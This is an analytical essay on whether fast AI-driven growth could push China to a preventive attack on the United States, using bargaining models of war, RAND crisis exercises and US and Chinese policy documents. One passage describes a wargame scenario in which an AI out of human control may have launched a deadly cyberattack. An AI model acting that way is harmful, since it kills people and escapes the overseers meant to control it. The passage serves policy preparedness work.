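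A rival might attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. In Fearon's account, a declining state makes a preventive attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, when the stronger state can demand more. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Germany's ally Austria-Hungary thought might break up its empire. Russia could have promised to hold back, but nobody would have believed the promise. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk a war, but he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

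A small calculation shows how growth enters. Let everything that the two sides dispute, now and in all later years, be worth 1 to a state that gets all of it. The declining rival's chance of winning a war is *p* this year and *p′* next year. War costs it *c*, and *d* is the weight it puts on everything after this year. It attacks if

*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × (*p′* − *c*)

The left-hand side is the value to the rival of fighting now. The right-hand side is the most the rival can get by waiting. This year the leader gives the rival everything in dispute, worth 1 − *d*. From next year on, the leader offers only as much as the rival could get by fighting then.

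In this example, each state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined output. Their economies start out equal, so *p* is 0.5. The example also sets *c* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.9, and the rival's economy grows at 2 percent. Attacking now is worth 0.40 to the rival.

**The rival's choice for different changes in power**

| What happens to the leader in one year | Rival's chance of winning next year | Value of waiting | Share of this year's disputed benefits the leader must give up to prevent war |
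|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2 percent | 50 percent | 0.46 | 40 percent |
| Grows 10 percent | 48 percent | 0.44 | 57 percent |
| Grows 30 percent | 44 percent | 0.41 | 94 percent |
| Grows 100 percent | 34 percent | 0.31 | Giving up everything isn't enough |
| Makes a sudden military advance | 10 percent | 0.10 | Giving up everything isn't enough |

If the leader's economy grows by 10 percent a year, the rival prefers to wait, because its chances of winning a war fall by only about 2 percentage points in a year. It would prefer to attack if the leader's growth passed about 33 percent. A sudden military advance by the leader is far more dangerous, because it leaves the rival with almost nothing to bargain with the next year.

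The last column shows how much the peaceful cases depend on large concessions by the leader. If the leader gave up only half of the disputed benefits this year, waiting would be worth 0.39 at 10 percent growth, and attacking would be slightly better. A government that has just pulled ahead may be unwilling to concede as much as the peaceful cases require.

Powell's general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) is that peace fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together save by not fighting. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep the peace by making a concession each year. Powell mentions differences in economic growth as one possible cause of a shift, but growth of 10 percent a year shifts power slowly.

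### What the rival believes about later years

The calculation extends only one year ahead. This is enough as long as the rival will still be able to fight next year, because the leader then has to keep offering it at least as much as it could get from a war. But the rival may think this is its last chance to fight, for example because the leader is moving its data centers underground or learning to stop missiles. It then has to compare a war now with everything it would get from peace later.

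Suppose the rival's share of the disputed benefits then follows its share of output. If the leader grows at 10 percent for one year and both grow at the same rate afterward, peace is worth 0.48 to the rival, well above the 0.40 it would get from attacking. If the leader grows at 10 percent forever and the rival stays at 2 percent, peace is worth only 0.36. The rival would attack if it expected the leader to keep growing faster for about nine years or longer. So 10 percent growth can lead to peace or war, depending on how soon the rival expects to match the leader's growth rate.

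Fears of a military surprise matter even more. A rival might assign some probability to the sudden advance in the table and otherwise expect growth as usual. If both sides grow at the same rate, attacking becomes the rival's better choice when that probability passes 17 percent. The threshold falls to 13 percent if the leader grows at 10 percent, and to 2 percent if the leader grows at 30 percent. Fast growth can therefore make war more likely even when it is not a good reason for war by itself, because weaker fears about other things are then enough to make attacking the better choice.

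A rival would also have trouble estimating any of these probabilities. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of research on preventive attacks against AI programs, notes that this uncertainty can encourage or discourage an attack. Leaders who don't know what AGI will do may fear the worst and feel strong pressure to attack, or they may hesitate to take a great risk to prevent a danger whose size and timing are unclear. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, argues that there is a significant risk of war shortly before one state gets AI far more capable than people.

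### Whether chances follow output

The example assumes that the country with the larger economy wins wars. But Fearon himself argues, in his chapter of Perry World House's collection, that even massive growth from AGI would give a country no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, at least for taking its territory. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

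He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can win even if it is much poorer. If he is right, *p′* hardly falls when the leader's output rises, so growth gives China no reason to attack.

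Fearon doubts that AGI could neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons. A successful first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. The target could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a port. These arguments make a convincing case that no leader could be sure such a strike would work. They are less reassuring about the months before a rival's defenses catch up, and Fearon accepts that delays could matter, particularly for conventional forces.

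In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND warns against relying too much on these models. He argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack even if American engineers knew this was impossible.

Nuclear weapons also do less to prevent small attacks than large ones. A rival could sabotage a training run or a power station without trying to conquer anyone, and a threat to respond with nuclear weapons would be hard to believe. In the example, sabotage certain to keep the two sides equal would raise the value of waiting to 0.46. At 10 percent growth, this is a gain of only 0.02, so sabotage would be worthwhile only if its drawbacks were very small. If it prevented a sudden military advance, the gain would be 0.36.

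### Richer states and better offers

Growth also gives both sides reasons to keep the peace. A richer country has more to lose in a war, but in the example at 10 percent growth, doubling the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the advantage of waiting only from 0.04 to 0.05. The value of attacking falls to 0.30, but the value of waiting also falls, to 0.35. War next year would be just as costly, so the rival's threats would be weaker and the leader would offer less.

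This result depends on how the two sides divide what they save by not fighting. In the example, the leader makes the demands and takes all the savings. Powell studies a version in which the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings. If the states care enough about the future, a war that destroys a tenth of everything at stake is rational only when the declining state's chance of winning drops by more than 11 percentage points. If war destroys three tenths, the drop must exceed 43 points. Wealth can therefore do much more to prevent war when the leader lets its rival share in the savings.

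The leader can also offer more as it grows. The example keeps the total in dispute fixed, which makes sense for a territory such as Taiwan. If the total instead grows with combined output, and a war now would prevent that growth, waiting is worth 0.46 to the rival at 10 percent growth, 0.45 at 30 percent and 0.42 at 100 percent, so it would rather wait in all three cases. A Chinese government that mainly wanted higher living standards would have good reason to let American growth continue if some of the gains reached China, but one that mainly wanted to be the strongest country in Asia would care about its share, which more output on both sides wouldn't improve.

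Even a generous offer works only if the rival believes the leader will keep its word. The leader can stop annual payments as soon as it feels strong enough, and it can cut off access to its AI just as easily. Because of this, and because large payments are expensive, cash is a poor way to calm a rival.

Offers that change the balance of power are more credible. Fearon points out that a rising state may have an incentive to give away or limit some sources of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. Similarly, European powers that gained territory once sometimes let the others make gains of their own. The nearest equivalent in AI would be giving the rival a copy of the model. The leader couldn't take the copy back, so the rival wouldn't have to trust any promise about it. But this would give up most of the lead, and a government that had spent years trying to stop China from copying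 American models would find it very hard to do.

A less drastic option is for the leader to limit what it builds, for instance by agreeing not to work on systems that could find nuclear submarines. That would deal with the most dangerous row of the table without reducing growth. However, the rival would need a way to check that the leader was complying, which could be hard because the same AI that designs fishing sonar might also help find submarines.

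### Threats or reassurance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using a rival's temptation to attack as a deterrent. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the attempt. They compare this to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, in which each side could destroy the other. Expecting sabotage, no state should want to make such a bid.

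Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks this would make war more likely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to attack, because AI progress has no obvious threshold and spies would struggle to measure it. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia. He adds that the comparison with the Cold War gets the logic backward, because nuclear peace rested on both sides being able to retaliate after an attack, which removed the reason to strike first.

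Mazarr proposes four policies. Under the first, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and would be open enough about their policies to make the promise more believable. They would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities and work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists designing biological weapons. The second is better intelligence on foreign AI. The third is continued investment, so that the United States never falls far enough behind to feel desperate. The fourth, which he considers the most important, is resilience. A country would hide, spread out and defend its data centers, protect its power and water systems against cyberattacks, and prepare its people to cope with disruption.

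He admits that promises alone would be weak, because the two countries trust each other too little. In the example, the other three policies work better because they don't depend on trust. Well-protected data centers make an attack less likely to succeed, which lowers the value of attacking now. Better intelligence makes a government less likely to imagine a military breakthrough that isn't happening. If the country that is behind invests, its future chances don't fall as far. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first, and they don't aim to win the race or slow it down.

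Mazarr's argument depends on his expectation that very capable AI will arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. If so, power shifts slowly and a rival can safely wait, as in the row for 10 percent growth. He has good evidence for this in the economy, since new technology takes years to change how factories and offices work. Hacking fits his expectation less well, because a new model can be much better at it than earlier models on the day of its release. He also notes that leaders who expected a sudden change might act on that belief even if the change were actually gradual.

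Making data centers more resilient can encourage a rival to attack before the work is finished. If China could damage American data centers now but not after two years of hardening, it would have a reason to act within those two years. The solution is to harden them early, while the American lead is small and neither side has much to gain from an attack. That is roughly the situation now, with a lead of four to nine months.

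## Crisis exercises and government conduct: what decision-makers do

Game models show what a government would do if it weighed its options carefully. Researchers can study how people reason in a crisis by inventing one and watching officials argue about it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of such an exercise at RAND, called Two Moonshots. Participants acted as senior advisers and had to recommend a course of action to the US president.

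In the first turn, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company said its system had crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI and asked the government for direct support.

The Chinese program would cost about 1 percent of China's annual output, and building new data centers for it could easily take more than 12 months. The participants asked, with good reason, whether the timetable was credible.

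### What the participants recommended

Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to remove bottlenecks for AI companies. They also saw ways to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They wanted the government to have an established way of working with the companies and to be able to judge for itself the technical claims about AI made by China and the American company.

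Participants disagreed about how hard to push against China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity than about falling behind would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

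Abraham and colleagues' model of a race depends on the same two judgments, how valuable it is to come first and how great the danger is. The model assumes that rival governments agree on these judgments, but in RAND's exercise even the advisers to a single government disagreed on them.

None of the takeaways that Predd and colleagues list mentions economic growth, and no recommendation in them depends on AI's effect on GDP. Participants did want to know whether a lead would last and what long-term advantages AGI would bring, which could include a richer economy. Investment and energy came up as ways to get better AI.

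The takeaways also don't mention any option that every participant refused. The closest participants came to refusing was being reluctant to take steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely. Their reluctance depended on how much they valued coming first.

The lack of discussion about growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scenario stops when a company says it has AGI. At that point no hospital or factory has used the system, and the government has no extra revenue yet. The exercise can show what advisers might think about in the first weeks of a lead, but by the second year, with output rising quickly, they might well be arguing about how to spend the extra revenue.

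### How much such exercises can show

Each exercise lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 participants and requires no preparation, according to another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that technology and world politics are otherwise much as they are today, which leaves little room for an economic boom.

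RAND chooses participants for their careers and knowledge. It starts with current and former officials whose offices deal with AI, then adds people from other security agencies and people whom earlier invitees recommend. The participants probably take AI more seriously than a typical cabinet would, and many are not officials. Smith and colleagues describe four runs of a different scenario, in which 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one of those runs, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts.

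Six runs are also very few. Even if all six groups had made the same choice and were a random sample of possible groups, up to 39 percent of other groups might choose differently, because if 61 percent of groups make a choice, all six would make it about one time in 20.

RAND has since added many more runs. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now counts hundreds of simulations. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe a later exercise about an AI-designed virus, which had ten runs and 119 participants. More runs make the results less dependent on luck, but participants who recommend a confrontation with China still face no real consequences, and no Chinese team responds to the move. Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction, and the exercises are much better suited to preparedness.

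The scenario that Smith and colleagues describe is still informative about uncertainty, which can make a preventive attack more or less likely. In it, a cyberattack on robots, vehicles, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants said that if China had done it, they would treat it as an act of war and prepare to stop Chinese moves around Taiwan. If an AI out of human control had done it, they would need China's help within days, and they couldn't do both. They also said not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward aggressive and preventive measures.

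In that case, uncertainty made participants more willing to use force. But people had already died, and a government that had only learned of a rival's progress might react less strongly. Participants discussed the economy mainly as something emergency measures could damage. They wanted to know what shutting down large numbers of connected machines would cost before they ordered it.

An older game, *Intelligence Rising*, produced similar results. Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games run over four years and report that AI races were destabilizing, that cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and countries were hard to reconcile. These lessons come from people who ran the games, so they may partly reflect what those people already believed about AI.

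### Growth in the White House's papers

In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House economists who advise the president, published a review of AI and growth titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialized pulled far ahead of the rest. The Council asks whether AI could cause a second divergence of this kind.

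The table lists estimates from Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Goldman Sachs and others, including the consulting firms Oxford Economics and PricewaterhouseCoopers. The highest estimate of AI's effect on the level of GDP comes from Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. The table converts the estimates that have a date into extra growth per year.

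**Estimates in the Council's January paper**

| Estimate | Rise in GDP from AI | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9 to 1.6 percent in 10 years | 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5 percent in 10 years | 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8 to 4 percent in 8 years | 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points |
| Goldman Sachs | 7 percent in 10 years | 0.7 percentage points |
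| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 1 to 15 percent in 10 years | 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20 to 45 percent in 10 years | 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points |

Even the top of the highest range would raise growth from 2 percent to just under 6. For growth to average 10 percent over the decade, AI would have to make GDP 113 percent larger than it would otherwise be, which is two and a half times the largest effect in the table.

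The Council's list also includes a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson, which concludes that the economy would grow by 45 percent a year if machines could do everything that people do. The other estimates on the list are all under 6 percent, so none is close to the 10 to 15 percent that Amodei expects. The Council says that the implications of AGI are generally outside the scope of its analysis, which covers AI that can do only some human tasks. It also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all aim to build AGI or something beyond it. The president's economists therefore know about the case in which growth would pass 10 percent, but they have left it for later study.

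They argue that the lowest estimates are probably too low, because investment in AI alone raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. That doesn't follow, because those estimates mostly concern what people will produce by using AI, not the building of data centers.

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the April 2026 Economic Report of the President, repeats the January paper's estimates and most of its text. It also leaves AGI aside. Its wording about other countries is slightly stronger, with "global supremacy" through technology exports instead of the January paper's "global dominance."

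Both papers use the comparison with the Industrial Revolution to link growth to national power. The administration says it will secure American leadership through faster innovation, more infrastructure, less regulation and more exports of American technology. But the papers' estimates give little reason to think that a country could grow enough during a short lead to become dominant. Even if the United States gained as much as Aldasoro and colleagues' highest estimate and its rivals gained nothing, its economy would grow by only about 2.5 percent relative to theirs in eight months.

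Exporting the technology would reduce even that, since the buyers' economies would grow too. The exports make more sense as a way to earn money and keep other countries from relying on China. The Council describes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, as a group of countries that recognize AI's importance for growth. It adds that the members' economies grew an average of 2.5 percent a year between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.1 percent for the G7, a group of large rich democracies. That growth came too early to be a result of the partnership, so the difference mostly reflects which countries joined.

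### What Washington did

The US government has had to choose between revenue from chip exports and its AI lead over China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department loosened its licensing rules to match in January 2026. If Chinese companies bought $40 billion worth, the government would receive $10 billion, a twentieth of the extra revenue from a first year of 10 percent growth. The sales would also give China hardware that helps it catch up.

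Supporters of such sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy American chips have less reason to help build a Chinese chip industry. The experience of French cotton spinners, who learned to compete behind a blockade, gives this argument some support. But in November the government moved in the opposite direction, adopting a rule against Chinese use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. A government that cared only about the length of its lead, or only about sales, would probably not have approved both the January change and the November rule.

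The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance," the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the computing power it needs. It also says many American policymakers and think tanks believe that whoever first reaches something like AGI will win by using it for strategic gain. People who believe this have a reason to protect even a lead of a few months, whatever happens to GDP.

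In June 2026, an executive order sought early government access to new models, and the government used export controls on Anthropic's models. Early access would help the government judge what a new system can do, which was the problem that troubled RAND's participants most. Export controls may slow foreign copying, but they also reduce the company's sales and keep foreign businesses from using the model. If growth had been the first priority, the government would have wanted as many paying customers as possible to use the best American models.

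The administration appears to have no public plan for spending the revenue from an AI boom. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a RAND report, Price and Suresh (2026) say that if a few companies make very large profits from AI that replaces workers, policymakers could consider regulating them, taxing them specially or nationalizing them. Nationalization would give the government the most direct control over AI during a lead. It would also be the hardest of these options to complete within eight months, since the owners would almost certainly go to court.

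### What Beijing plans

China's main plan for AI in the economy is "AI Plus," which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025. It calls for AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Its targets for adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications are more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The plan's goal for 2035 is for China to have entered a new stage of an "intelligent economy and intelligent society."

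How much growth these targets imply depends on what officials count. If 70 percent of workers used AI for 2 percent of their work, AI would do 1.4 percent of all work, about the same share as in the United States in mid-2026. A much more demanding reading is that people should use AI for 90 percent of the work it can do. With the AI abilities and cost savings in Anthropic's modest scenario, and the American labor share, that would raise total factor productivity by a cumulative 3 percent or so by 2030. With the abilities and savings in the extreme scenario, the gain would be about 22 percent. The adoption target is therefore compatible with very fast growth only if somebody builds far better AI.

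The plan fits Ding's theory that countries rise by spreading a technology widely, but it doesn't rule out Chinese interest in AGI. SCSP (2025) reports that at least two Chinese national programs, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, openly aim for it. It also reports that President Xi Jinping wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that the United States had no national program with AGI in its name. SCSP wants the American government to do more, so it has a reason to stress the contrast. Two research institutes also fall far short of the crash program in RAND's scenario, and private companies in the United States were already spending heavily to reach AGI without a government program.

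Chinese economic targets are far more modest. The government aimed for growth of about 5 percent in 2025, and in 2020 Xi said that China could double its economy by 2035, which takes 4.7 percent a year. The Council of Economic Advisers thinks AI-led growth may be especially important to China because its growth has slowed so much. If so, AI would help China keep growing at 4 or 5 percent as its workforce shrinks, rather than return to the 10 percent of earlier decades.

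China has answered American controls mainly with controls of its own. In October 2025 it announced broad new licensing rules for exports of rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic parts. It suspended most of the rules for a year after Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, which creates demand for Chinese ones. These measures are much milder than the attacks in the models of strategic choice. But those models predict restraint while the gap is small, so they could still be right about what China would do if it expected to fall far behind.

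At the same time, China presents itself as a partner. Its 2025 global action plan for AI calls for international cooperation on development and regulation. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, argues that China has a record of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, so shared rules would mostly restrain the United States (NIPP, 2026). This objection is serious for promises that nobody can check, but weaker for agreements with good verification.

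Daniels and Dohmen (2026) write in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that China also hopes to gain influence by spreading its technology abroad. They want the United States to respond by giving more support to its own open models and adjusting its export controls. If both governments compete to supply the rest of the world, other countries will get the benefits of AI sooner, and neither the U.S. nor the Chinese economy will easily outgrow theirs.

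### A lead without a plan for the growth

The American government is trying to stay ahead of China, though it has been willing to sell part of its advantage. The Chinese government is trying to get AI into every part of its economy while it catches up. Neither seems to be planning for growth of 10 percent, and a budget office that expects 2 percent has no extra revenue to allocate.

Either government may have secret plans. Governments can also change course quickly after a major event, as the United States did after Pearl Harbor. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises and specific incidents, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for officials to settle everything in advance. The lack of a plan today is therefore poor evidence of what a president would do after a year of very fast growth.

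A government that waits for the growth to show up in GDP figures may find out too late. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends. If growth jumped on the first day of a quarter, officials would see the first figure after about four months and the second after about seven. Quarterly growth is erratic, so one strong quarter wouldn't convince many people. With a lead of eight months, the government would have about one month left after the second figure to decide what to do with the money.
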